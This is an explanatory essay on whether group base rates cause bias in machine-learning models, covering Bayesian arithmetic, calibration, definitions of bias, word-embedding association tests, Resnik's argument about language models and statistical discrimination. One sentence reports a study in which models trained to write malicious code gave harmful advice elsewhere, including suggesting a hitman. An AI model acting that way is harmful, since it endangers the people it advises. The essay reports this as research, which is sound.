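# Group base rates as a source of model bias, and whether models should keep them

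## Priors, base rates and the several meanings of bias

Machine-learning models learn from past data, such as loan files, court records, medical charts or, for language models, large amounts of text. These data contain information about groups as well as individuals. For instance, most of the nurses in them are women. A model can learn these frequencies and use them to make predictions about one person. Researchers disagree about how much of what people call model bias comes from these frequencies, and about whether models should use them at all.

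If a man and a woman have each performed surgery, how likely is each of them to be a doctor? Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, asked people a version of this question and argued that the statistically correct answer gives the man the higher probability. The argument is that about two thirds of doctors in the United States are men, and some people who perform surgery are not doctors, because nurses carry out minor procedures such as cutting out skin cancers. When a model answers the same question, some people will call it sexist if it gives the man and the woman different probabilities, and others will call it inaccurate if it gives them the same one.

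### The arithmetic of the surgery case

A *base rate* is the share of a group for which something is true, such as the share of women on a hospital's staff who are doctors. A *prior* is the probability assigned to a claim before considering evidence about the particular case, and the base rate of the person's group is one natural choice for it. *Individuating evidence* is information about the particular person rather than the group, such as the fact that she performed surgery. Its strength is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

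Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 30% becomes odds of 3 to 7:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 men and 1,000 women on its staff, 30% of the men and 10% of the women are doctors. In a given year, 45% of the doctors of either sex perform surgery, as do 5% of the other staff, so the likelihood ratio is 9. For a man who operated, the odds of being a doctor rise from 3/7 to 27/7, a probability of 79%. For a woman who operated, they rise from 1/9 to 1, a probability of 50%. A head count gives the same result, since 135 doctors and 35 other staff operated among the men, compared with 45 of each among the women.

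The two people did the same thing, and it carried the same weight in both calculations, yet the gap between them grew from 20 percentage points to 29.

| Likelihood ratio | Man | Woman | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| 4 | 63% | 31% | 32 |
| 9 | 79% | 50% | 29 |
| 99 | 98% | 92% | 6 |
| 999 | 99.8% | 99.1% | 0.7 |

In every row, the man's odds are 27/7, or about 3.9, times the woman's, because multiplying both odds by the same number doesn't change their ratio. A fixed odds ratio means a large difference in probability near 50% and a tiny one near certainty. So moderate evidence about a person can widen a gap in probability that stronger evidence would almost remove.

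Group membership is irrelevant when the evidence settles the matter. If no nurse ever performed surgery, the likelihood ratio would be infinite and both people would certainly be doctors. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports that two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, started from priors that favoured the man. Given a pair made up of one doctor and one nurse, their median estimates that the man was the doctor were about 73% and 67%. But in at least 99% of trials they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, which makes the person's sex irrelevant once surgery is observed. Most of the human participants in the study by Cao and colleagues thought that some nurses do perform surgery, which keeps the ratio finite and the prior relevant.

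Group membership can also become irrelevant while the outcome is still uncertain. Suppose the hospital holds a lottery for parking permits, open to all its doctors and nobody else. A man on the staff is more likely than a woman to get one. But once we know that a woman is a doctor, her chance is the same as any male doctor's. In symbols, P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome, X the evidence and A the group. Cao and colleagues call this the Markov condition and point out that accuracy and equal treatment do not conflict when it holds.

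The calculation above is also based on the assumption that surgery is equally strong evidence of being a doctor for both sexes, which may not be true. If women who are not doctors were almost never in an operating theatre, surgery would be stronger evidence for a woman than for a man. Her likelihood ratio would have to be about 35, compared with his 9, for her probability of being a doctor to reach his 79%.

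People easily confuse the share of doctors who are men with the share of men who are doctors. In the imaginary hospital, three quarters of the doctors are men. If it had 3,000 women instead of 1,000 and both rates stayed the same, half the doctors would be women, although a man would still be three times as likely as a woman to be a doctor. *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* reports four experiments, with 9,002 participants, on what people infer from the make-up of a pool's top performers. Participants received true information but did not allow for the sizes of the groups, so they underestimated people from the smaller group.

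### Why training recovers group frequencies

A model can learn a base rate in training without anyone entering it. Developers usually train models to minimise prediction error, and for probabilities the usual measure of error is *cross-entropy*, also known as logistic loss. If a model gives an event the probability p, its loss is −log p when the event happens and −log(1−p) when it does not, so confident mistakes produce very large losses.

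Take all the cases that look alike to the model, and suppose the event happens in a share q of them. The model's average loss on those cases is

−q log p − (1−q) log(1−p)

The slope of this expression with respect to p is −q/p + (1−q)/(1−p), which is zero only where p equals q, so the prediction with the lowest loss is the frequency in the data. If the inputs include sex, men and women become separate sets of cases, and the predictions with the lowest loss for the hospital staff are 30% and 10%. With equal numbers of men and women, a model that gave everyone 20% would be right on average, but its average loss would be 0.500 (using natural logarithms), against 0.468 for a model that tells the groups apart. Training lowers the loss by moving the two predictions apart. The formula has no term that distinguishes sex from blood pressure or any other useful input.

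A model that reaches these frequencies has a property with a name of its own. *Calibration* means that among people with a score of p, a share p turn out to have the predicted property. *Calibration within groups* requires this of each group separately, or in symbols E[Y | f(X), A] = f(X), where f(X) is the score. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that ordinary training tends towards calibration within groups even if nobody asks for it. Write L(f) for the model's average loss and L* for the loss of the best possible predictor that uses both the features and the group label. The average calibration error is then at most

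4 √((L(f) − L*) / κ)

where κ is a constant that depends on the loss function and equals 1 for squared error. A model whose loss is close to the best possible must therefore be close to calibrated in each group. Liu and colleagues tested this on the UCI Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, and on records of pretrial defendants in Broward County, Florida. The scores came out fairly close to calibrated, even where the group label was not among the inputs.

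If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates have different average scores. Making those averages equal requires giving up some calibration. Liu and colleagues showed that a model moves further from equal averages as its loss approaches the optimum.

The theorem guarantees little for a model whose loss is far from L*. This gap can arise because the model is too simple, because there is too little data, or because group membership matters to the outcome and the other inputs do not reveal it. Calibration is also a limited measure of a model's quality. A model that ignored the surgery and gave every man 30% and every woman 10% would be perfectly calibrated within groups, but it could not distinguish one woman from another.

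Developers first train language models with the same loss, applied to predicting the next word or word fragment. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the intuition for why this should produce calibrated answers. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss, and long training should make such an easy improvement. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. Base models, which have been through only this first stage of training, were well calibrated when they answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first. Later reinforcement learning to follow instructions broke the calibration.

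That is good evidence for the mechanism, but the test questions covered topics like trivia and mathematics, and calibration on those does not establish calibration within groups of people. Next-word prediction also recovers frequencies in text. If men make up a larger share of surgeons in novels and news reports than in hospitals, a model can match its training data perfectly and still be wrong about the share in hospitals.

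### Four meanings of "bias"

Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines algorithmic bias broadly enough to include outcomes that are discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate or merely disparate. A system can have one of these faults without the others. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) surveys the technical literature and finds that definitions overlap, contradict each other or are missing. Most of the argument about base rates involves four meanings of bias.

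*Systematic statistical error* is a mismatch between the model and the world. If the true rates are 30% and 10% and the model has learned 40% and 5%, it is biased in this sense. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) traces such errors to two main sources. One is sampling, as when a bank finds out who repays only among the people it lent money to. The other is measurement. Police data record arrests, so if officers arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal than it is.

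*Prior assumption* is the older technical sense of "bias". The computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the word in 1980 for a learner's preference for some functions over others, and Hellström and colleagues explain that every learner needs one. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of data, and most of them fail on new cases. Whether a strong assumption helps depends on whether it is true. *How to Shift Bias* calculates the statistical error for a learner that relies on a built-in guess with strength s and otherwise on data that mislead it with probability p. The error is (1−s)p if the guess is right and (1−s)p + s if it is wrong. With s at 0.8 and p at 0.05, the error is 0.01 if the guess is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

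A learned base rate is not quite a bias in Tom Mitchell's sense, although people often confuse the two. Mitchell's bias is in place before any data arrive, whereas a model learns a base rate from the data and only then uses it as a prior when it makes a prediction about a new person.

*Difference between groups* is the sense used by the International Organization for Standardization, which defines bias as any systematic difference in the treatment of some people or groups compared with others. A gap counts as bias here whether or not it is accurate, but there are many gaps to measure. In the hospital example, suppose a program labels anyone whose probability of being a doctor is 50% or more as a "doctor". Among people who are not doctors, 5% of the men and 5% of the women wrongly get the label. Among doctors, 45% of the men and 45% of the women get it. Both rates are the same for men and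 women, but the label is correct for 79% of the men who get it and only 50% of the women.

Benger and Ligett (2026) note in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that even perfectly calibrated scores, including true probabilities, generally lose this equality, usually called *predictive parity*, once a cut-off turns them into decisions. Moving the cut-off also changes the results, even though the probabilities stay the same. At a cut-off of 60%, the hospital program finds 135 of the 300 male doctors and none of the 100 female doctors.

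The best-known real case is COMPAS, a tool that many American states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. But among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high risk significantly more often than white people. The journalists who called the tool biased and the company that denied it were using different measures of bias.

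*Unjust treatment* is the kind of bias that most news reports and most laws are concerned with, and it depends on what someone does with a prediction. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly brings it to a game cheats the other players, but nobody is harmed if a class of students builds the same die openly for a challenge in which the teacher rewards the whole class for rolling sixes. Legal and moral standards for unjust treatment can also differ. The philosophers David Danks and Alex London therefore treat a breach of anti-discrimination law and a breach of moral principle as separate kinds of bias, in a scheme summarised in *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024).

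Emory and Grossman also claim that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. That looks mistaken, at least if statistical bias means a mismatch with the world. Mitchell and colleagues consider a case in which crime is measured perfectly. The data would contain no statistical bias but would still reflect whatever injustice had shaped the crime rates, including past decisions about what to count as a crime.

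The hospital program is a smaller example of the same point. Its figures of 79% for men and 50% for women contain no statistical error. Suppose the hospital used them to decide whose credentials to check at the theatre door, and stopped everyone below 60%. Every female doctor who had operated would have to show her credentials, while all the men who had operated would walk through, including the 35 who were not doctors. The women would have a complaint that an audit of the model's accuracy could not resolve, whether or not it was justified. By contrast, a program that overstated everyone's chances by five points would be wrong about everybody, but by the same amount for each sex.

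### Two questions

The question "Is the model biased because of base rates?" therefore combines two questions that need different kinds of answer. The first is where the group differences in a model's output come from. They might reflect accurate frequencies, errors in the data, or distortions that arise in training, and experiments can help to tell these apart. The second is whether a model should keep the frequencies, lose them, or encode them without using them. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how much accuracy would be lost by removing them, but also on what people owe one another.

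Whether group base rates are accurate is a separate question from whether a model should use them, but people often treat an answer to the first as an answer to the second. Defenders of a model point out that it only reflects reality, as if that justified using the rates. Critics point to flaws in the data, as if correcting them would make the rates acceptable to use.

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues that differences that come entirely from accurate rates should stay in the prediction. On this view, the model should describe the world as it is, including its objectionable inequalities, and the rule that turns predictions into decisions should correct for them. One reason is that nobody can detect an unjust gap, such as one between men's and women's chances of finding work, without an accurate description of it. Mitchell and colleagues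 start from equally accurate data but stress the danger that it may record social structures that run counter to the decision-maker's goals once a policy encodes them. Better measurement would not settle which consideration should matter more in a given use.

Now suppose the model has learned rates of 40% for men and 5% for women, when the true rates are 30% and 10%. Both sides have a reason to correct this error. After the correction, the model still gives a man three times the prior it gives a woman, and the two sides still disagree about whether it should.

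## The claim that model bias is prior information learned from data

If ordinary training picks up group frequencies from the data, much of what people call model bias may simply be learned information that somebody objects to. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), computer scientists at Princeton and Bath, argued for this view in a draft called *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They published a much revised version in *Science* (2017) as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

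They start by saying that bias in machine learning generally means prior information, and that nothing can act intelligently without some. This definition is broader than Tom Mitchell's because it includes frequencies that a model has learned from text.

The draft uses the word "prejudice" only for the part of this information that has harmful consequences. A program that handles language well has to learn how people use words, and those patterns of use include the pleasantness of flowers, the share of nurses who are women, and contempt for some groups. A pattern is a prejudice if harm follows when somebody acts on it, and word counts don't record that harm. So a program that has only the text cannot separate the prejudices from the other patterns. Narayanan makes a more cautious claim in the announcement of the draft, Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, which is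 that algorithms have no good way to tell prejudices, facts about the world and innocuous associations apart.

What counts as harmful also differs between cultures and changes over time. Psychologists have found that people stigmatise mental illness more than physical illness. Caliskan and colleagues found the same pattern in text, and asked whether the pattern is a prejudice and who should decide whether to correct it.

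### How the association test works

The evidence comes from a machine version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the human test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can. For example, they press one key for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words. When the experimenter switches the pairing, so that flowers share a key with unpleasant words, most people slow down. Psychologists treat the delay as a measure of association.

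Caliskan and colleagues applied the same idea to *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of about 300 numbers calculated from the words that appear near it. Words that appear near similar words get similar lists. The researchers used GloVe, an existing set of embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. They measured the similarity of two lists by treating them as arrows in space and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

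The Word Embedding Association Test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that the word is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

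d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

If the flowers averaged 0.08 and the insects −0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across all the words, d would be 0.14/0.09, or about 1.6. To check whether chance could explain the result, the test divides the same target words into two equal sets in other ways and counts how often the difference is larger.

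The standard deviation covers both sets of targets, so it is always at least half the gap between their averages, and d can never exceed 2. It would reach 2 if every flower had the same score and every insect had the same lower score, however small the gap. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly two lists of words separate, not how far a program's decisions would shift as a result.

Caliskan and colleagues repeated eight published IAT findings with GloVe, and then with a second set of embeddings, word2vec, built from about 100 billion words of Google News:

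| Targets and attributes | People (IAT) | Web text | News text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments and weapons; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European-American and African-American names; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male and female names; career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics and arts; male and female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
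| Science and arts; male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental and physical disease; temporary and permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young and old people's names; pleasant and unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The human figures are not on the same scale as the others, because they describe variation among people and the others describe variation among words. In the web text, every association appeared in the expected direction. In the news text, the difference between European-American and African-American names was much smaller, and the difference between young and old people's names disappeared. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller body of text, in which many of the names are rare. They may be right, but journalists may also write about people differently from the rest of the web, and the results fit either explanation.

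They also tested the names from a field experiment on hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent nearly 5,000 résumés in answer to 1,300 job advertisements, varying only the names, and found that applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the web text, these names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than the African-American names were, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant words. This is consistent with employers absorbing such associations from language, but it is weak evidence, since attitudes shared by writers and employers could produce both results. Bryson (2017) makes a similar distinction in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True*, writing that the work shows children could learn prejudice from word use alone but not whether they do.

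### Which of the associations are base rates

In a second test, Caliskan and colleagues compared embeddings with statistics about the world. They scored 50 occupation words by how much closer each was to female words than to male ones. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, based on 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For 50 first names that both men and women have, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

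The embeddings rank occupations by their share of women quite accurately, without having been given employment statistics. This is good evidence that text contains information about group frequencies and that models learn it in training. It does not establish that the learned frequencies are the right size, because scaling up all the scores by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged. A correlation of 0.90 is therefore compatible with amplification, in which a model exaggerates real differences.

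The effect of an association also depends on how a program uses it. When Caliskan and colleagues gave Google Translate two Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun, it returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." If a translator has to pick one pronoun and always picks the more likely one, it will use that pronoun every time, even when it is right in only a modest majority of cases.

The pleasantness scores for European-American and African-American names can't be checked against a true figure, the way a model's estimate of the share of nurses who are women can. They reflect what writers have chosen to write about and how they have written about it. The draft gives the example of a program that rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word is. If an actor's European-American name is replaced with an African-American one, the review's score falls. The lower score can't be defended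 as more accurate, because the name contains no information about the reviewer's opinion of the film.

Bryson reports being told that the work had proved prejudices true, and rejects the idea. People associate the right hand with good and the left hand with bad, although for centuries almost nobody in Europe has believed that the left side of the body is bad. In the original IAT experiments, Korean Americans found Korean names more pleasant than Japanese ones and Japanese Americans found the opposite, so the two groups cannot both have been responding to a fact about the names.

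In the same post, however, Bryson suggests that stereotypes may just be real-world regularities that society has decided to change. That fits the occupation scores well, but not the left-hand example. All eight associations in the table can be information learned from data, but accurate base rates explain only some of them. An argument for keeping true frequencies therefore doesn't support keeping the pleasantness scores, even though the embeddings acquired both in the same way.

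### What changed between the draft and the published paper

In the draft, Caliskan and colleagues made a much stronger claim. They wrote that bias is "identical to meaning", so nobody can use language meaningfully without human bias, and removing it from an embedding must damage meaning and accuracy. In the comments under Princeton CITP's post, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected that although the word "doctor" correlates with men, maleness is no part of what it means. If the draft defined meaning to include such correlations, he argued, then "bias is meaning" was true by definition and the experiments had not shown it. Bryson replied that saying all bias is meaning was perhaps going too far, but kept the underlying idea that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use.

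The published paper drops the sentence about meaning and removes the word "necessarily" from the title. It keeps the prediction that a system which learns enough about language to understand and produce it will also acquire historical associations, some of them objectionable. In a later update to a blog post about the draft, Bryson (2016) calls the *Science* version more accurate and says the authors were slightly mortified by parts of the earlier one.

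The vocabulary also changed between the draft and the published paper. In the draft, a piece of information could itself be a prejudice. In the published paper, associations that come from harmful parts of culture are "stereotyped", and only actions based on them are "prejudiced". By the published definitions, a model's learned link between women and nursing is a stereotype, and using that link to rank job applicants, for example, is prejudiced.

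The draft also attacked a new method from Bolukbasi and colleagues for removing gender stereotypes from embeddings. It argued that a program should keep such associations but not act on them. Bryson had already asked, in the title of an earlier post, whether people would know what they were saying if someone used AI to delete human bias. The published paper calls the Bolukbasi method complementary work and recommends explicit rules for acceptable behaviour. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan likewise proposes treating biases as part of language and specifying separately which are acceptable. Bryson's example is a phone keyboard, which predicts the next word from what people usually write but does not complete certain words.

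### Three statements about nurses

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2025) extends the argument from embeddings to the models behind chatbots. A language model is a probability distribution over strings of words, and training brings it as close as possible to the distribution of text that people produce. Resnik thinks a model cannot get very close without capturing much of what leads people to write as they do, including grammar, a rough grasp of physics, and racial and sexual stereotypes.

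He compares three statements that are true in present-day America: nurses are healthcare workers, nurses are likely to wear blue at work, and nurses are likely to wear dresses on formal occasions. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means, while the other two are only facts about the present. Nobody minds if a program uses blue clothing to guess who is a nurse, but it would be offensive to assume a woman at a party is a nurse because she is wearing a dress.

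Suppose 20 of the 1,000 guests at such a party are nurses, and that 18 of the nurses and half of the other guests wear dresses, while everyone else wears a suit. A guest in a dress is then almost nine times as likely to be a nurse as a guest in a suit (3.5% against 0.4%). That comparison is statistically sound, but the assumption people object to, that a guest in a dress is a nurse, is rude and would be wrong about 96% of the time.

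In training text, "nurse" often appears near both "hospital" and "she". The loss rewards a model for predicting either pattern and has no term that distinguishes a definition from a social fact. Resnik concludes that language models have no basis for telling them apart.

The premise about the loss is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. People write about the three statements differently. They use the phrase "male nurse", discuss why so few men go into nursing, and complain when patients mistake a female surgeon for a nurse. A model has to predict those sentences too, so representing the difference between the statements would lower its loss. Embeddings benefit much less from representing it. One commenter under Narayanan's post noted that a rant against the association between men and programming would probably strengthen it in an embedding, since the rant puts the same words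 together. But a large language model processes whole sentences, and it can better predict what comes next if it distinguishes a rant from an endorsement.

The education technologist Stephen Downes (2025) doubts the same step, writing that it is not clear that language models lack a way to separate patterns that come from meaning from statistical generalisations. Resnik concedes that he has no proof, and asks critics for a counter-argument or for evidence that goes beyond asking a model what it thinks. This condition is reasonable, because Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models described African Americans positively when asked directly but showed prejudice against speakers of African American dialect. Yet that study also relied on the models' behaviour, in this case hypothetical decisions about people. If such indirect tests can reveal a hidden bias, they can also count as evidence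 when they don't find one.

A narrower version of Resnik's claim still holds. Even if a model represents the difference between uniforms and party clothes, next-word prediction provides no reason to use one and ignore the other, so that reason has to come from another source.

### Whether human feedback can supply the difference

Developers also use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the language model further to produce answers that score well. Resnik argues that this cannot fix model bias.

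Part of his case is about the raters, who are told, for example, to look out for "abusive, threatening, or offensive language" when they judge answers, though people disagree about what is offensive. In his view, rating replaces the poorly understood biases of an enormous number of writers with those of far fewer raters. The ratings also go out of date when norms change, as those about shaking hands did within weeks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

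Another part of the argument is about the training objective, which penalizes moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, training can produce gibberish that gets high scores. But a penalty that protects everything useful the model has learned will also protect its stereotypes. This explains why feedback training is a compromise, but does not show that the compromise must fail. The penalty applies to the total amount of change and gives stereotypes no special protection, so a change that affects only a few kinds of answer may incur only a small penalty.

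Resnik also doubts that developers can control what they change. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write malicious computer code, and the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. One suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. Resnik compares bias removal to squeezing a balloon, and in Maryland Today's *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems Whack-a-Mole Style, UMD Researcher Says* he describes a fix in one place causing trouble in another. The experiment is a warning about side effects, but it is also evidence against the idea that later training has only superficial effects, since narrow training changed the models' behaviour widely. Training in good behaviour might also spread to unrelated subjects.

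Resnik also replies to a reader who asked for evidence that biased language models cause unmanageable harm. He found very few systematic studies of actual harm, because researchers nearly always test models in artificial settings. He answers that signs of potential harm are enough to delay a new drug. This argument justifies caution, but the size of the problem remains unknown.

He responds to the objection that people are biased too by saying that engineers can change a design, and that society has long experience of anticipating human prejudice. Many Black American parents, for example, prepare their children for encounters with the police. Nobody has comparable experience with language models. He admits that models built on other principles might be less useful, at least for a while, but thinks developers could choose to accept that.

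In his most important reply, Resnik agrees that his conclusion could change if his assumptions do. He assumes a general-purpose model trained on a huge and largely unselected body of text, with no evidence from outside text. The inevitability in his title therefore depends on how developers build their models.

As a remedy, Resnik favours models that keep a word's conventional meaning separate from what people convey with it in context. He writes that nothing in the conventional meaning of "nurse" concerns gender, which puts him closer to Daumé than to the 2016 draft. But this separation would not be enough. It would distinguish healthcare, which is part of the word's meaning, from blue uniforms and dresses, which are not. It would not distinguish the uniforms from the dresses, which is the distinction that matters for harmful bias. For that, Resnik turns to principles, written by people,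 that specify which properties a model may not use for which inferences. Caliskan and colleagues had also concluded that the standard has to come from outside the data.

### Resnik's two formulas

Resnik offers two formulas as a first attempt at making bias measurable. Both use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a probability p from a probability q is

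D(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q))

which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. The first formula defines bias as

B = 1 / D(output given the input ‖ output ignoring the input)

A program that sticks to its prior whatever the input has a divergence of zero and so an infinite bias. For harmful bias, Resnik changes what the formula compares:

B_h = 1 / D(output given the input ‖ output given the input without forbidden information)

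The hospital from the surgery example provides a test. Doctors make up 20% of its whole staff and 69% of the people who performed surgery. Take a woman who operated, and treat her sex as the forbidden information. Five programs estimate the probability that she is a doctor:

| What the program uses | Its estimate for her | B | B_h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her | 20% | infinite | infinite |
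| Sex only | 10% | 27 | 27 |
| Surgery only | 69% | 1.8 | infinite |
| Both, accurately | 50% | 4.5 | 12 |
| Both, exaggerating sex | 25% | 135 | 2.4 |

The last program gives women who operated 25% and men who operated 93%, which keeps the average for everyone who operated at 69%.

The first formula treats a completely rigid program as Resnik intends. But because sex is part of the input, the program that judges her by sex alone comes out less biased than the one that uses none of the input. The formula takes the rate for the whole staff as the prior and treats a group's base rate as evidence. It would also assign infinite bias to a good program whose input happened to be uninformative, although under Bayes' rule such a program should stay at its prior.

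The second formula should not take the inverse. As written, it gives an infinite score for harmful bias to the two programs that make no use of sex, and the lowest score to the one that exaggerates its role. The inverse suits the first formula, where closeness to the comparison distribution is a fault, but in the second formula closeness is the ideal. Without the inverse, the last column would read 0, 0.04, 0, 0.08 and 0.41, which is a sensible order. This error does not affect Resnik's verbal argument.

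Even with the corrected formula, someone has to decide what information to remove. Resnik's example of forbidden information is anything "related to protected demographic categories". In the hospital, 170 men and 90 women operated, so surgery is related to sex. Under a strict reading, it would be removed, and the program would have no information left to use.

### Biases that developers might want to keep

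A formula that gives every working program some bias raises the question of which biases are worth having. Waters and Honenberger (2025) address this question in *AI biases as asymmetries*. They follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly in defining bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context, as when a coin lands on heads more often than tails. The world is full of asymmetries, so a model without any would describe it badly. They conclude that developers should accept many biases and even amplify some.

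They give three grounds for keeping a bias. It may match a real asymmetry in what the model describes, in which case developers should preserve it but prevent unfair effects on decisions. It may reflect a preference people have deliberately adopted, such as a correction for past unfairness. Or it may reduce random error more than it adds systematic error, which statisticians call the *bias-variance trade-off*.

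Base rates illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the hospital estimates the share of women who are doctors from a random sample of 20 women, when the true share is 10%. The sample share is right on average, but it varies from sample to sample, and its average squared error is about 0.1 × 0.9 / 20, or 0.0045. If the hospital averages the sample share with the hospital-wide 20%, the new estimate is five percentage points too high on average. This adds 0.0025 to the average squared error, but the part due to random variation falls to a quarter of what it was, about 0.0011, so the total drops to about 0.0036. If the hospital had used 40% instead of 20%, the total would have risen to about 0.024. Waters and Honenberger make the general point that a bias can help only if it is the right one.

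To decide which biases to reject, they ask whether a bias is unacceptably inaccurate, whether it is unacceptably unfair, and whether it departs unacceptably from a standard of good reasoning. They apply these tests to two associations in a language model's embeddings. They judge a stronger link from "male" to "prostate" than from "female" to "prostate" acceptable, with no action needed. They judge a stronger link from "male" to "doctor" than from "female" to "doctor" unacceptable, and say developers should consider retraining the model on debiased data or using human feedback to counteract it.

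The difference between these verdicts depends entirely on fairness. Accuracy does not explain it, since most American doctors are men, and neither does any obvious standard of reasoning. But asking whether an association is unfair in an unacceptable way only restates the disagreement. Waters and Honenberger do say that their questions are a guide to the evidence and arguments people should look for, and that no single criterion will sort every case. But the verdict on doctors is also hard to reconcile with their own advice to preserve a bias that matches the world and control its effects on decisions.

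They follow that advice more closely for criminal records. If a racial gap in reoffending remains after checks for sampling and measurement errors, they would treat it as an accurate description, ask whether the gap itself is fair, and make sure decisions based on the model do not perpetuate any unfairness behind it.

An example in the 2016 draft makes the verdict on doctors easier to assess because it specifies how the association is used. Caliskan and colleagues point out that gender stereotypes about occupations would be bad in a program that judges job applicants, but would be exactly the information needed in a program that analyses old job advertisements to find out whether men or women did the work.

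## The case for keeping group base rates

The argument for using group base rates in decisions about individuals is older than machine learning. In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps published a model of an employer who has no dislike of any group but still judges applicants with the same test score differently. The employer wants productive workers, and the test measures their ability imperfectly. In Phelps's model, the best estimate of an applicant's ability is

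estimate = r × test score + (1 − r) × group average

where r is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability.

Suppose two applicants both score 80 on a test, one from a group that averages 70 and the other from a group that averages 60. If the test's reliability, r, is 0.5, the employer's estimates are 75 and 70. If r is 0.9, they are 79 and 78. The group average is the prior, so it affects the estimate less when the test is more reliable.

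Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, which means treating a person differently because of a true or supposed average of their group, without disliking the group. In Gary Becker's earlier theory, employers gave up profit to avoid people they disliked, so they should eventually have lost out to competitors. In Phelps's model, an employer who ignores the group average makes worse hires and loses money.

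Kenneth Arrow complicated the argument in 1973 by pointing out that employers' expectations can affect whether workers choose to acquire skills that employers cannot fully observe. If employers expect few people in a group to be skilled, they offer that group fewer good jobs, so its members have less reason to train and fewer of them do. Two groups with the same talents can then end up with different rates of skill, and the employers' beliefs about both will be accurate.

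These models make gaps in real decisions hard to interpret. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) report that American mortgage lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants substantially more often than white and Asian applicants, and that Black and Hispanic borrowers also defaulted substantially more often. The gap in rejections might reflect dislike, statistical discrimination or differences in individual finances, and we can't tell which from the rejection and default rates alone.

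### Who bears the errors

Defenders of base rates point out that leaving out a relevant rate also harms people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same criminal record, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women would reoffend if a court released them before trial. A model that doesn't use sex gives all 200 a risk of 30%. If the court detains everyone whose risk is above 25%, it detains all the women, 80 of whom would not have reoffended. A model that used sex would have given the women a risk of 20%, and the court would have released them. If the cut-off is 35% instead, a court using the first model releases everyone, including 40 men who reoffend.

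*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) mentions early findings that a risk tool developed for the American federal courts was calibrated by race but not by sex. The philosopher Benjamin Eva argues in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024) that scores should reflect real differences between groups. One reason he gives is that predicting similar rates of reoffending for men and women, when women reoffend much less, would be plainly unfair to women. Leaving out a relevant group rate can also make medical predictions less accurate.

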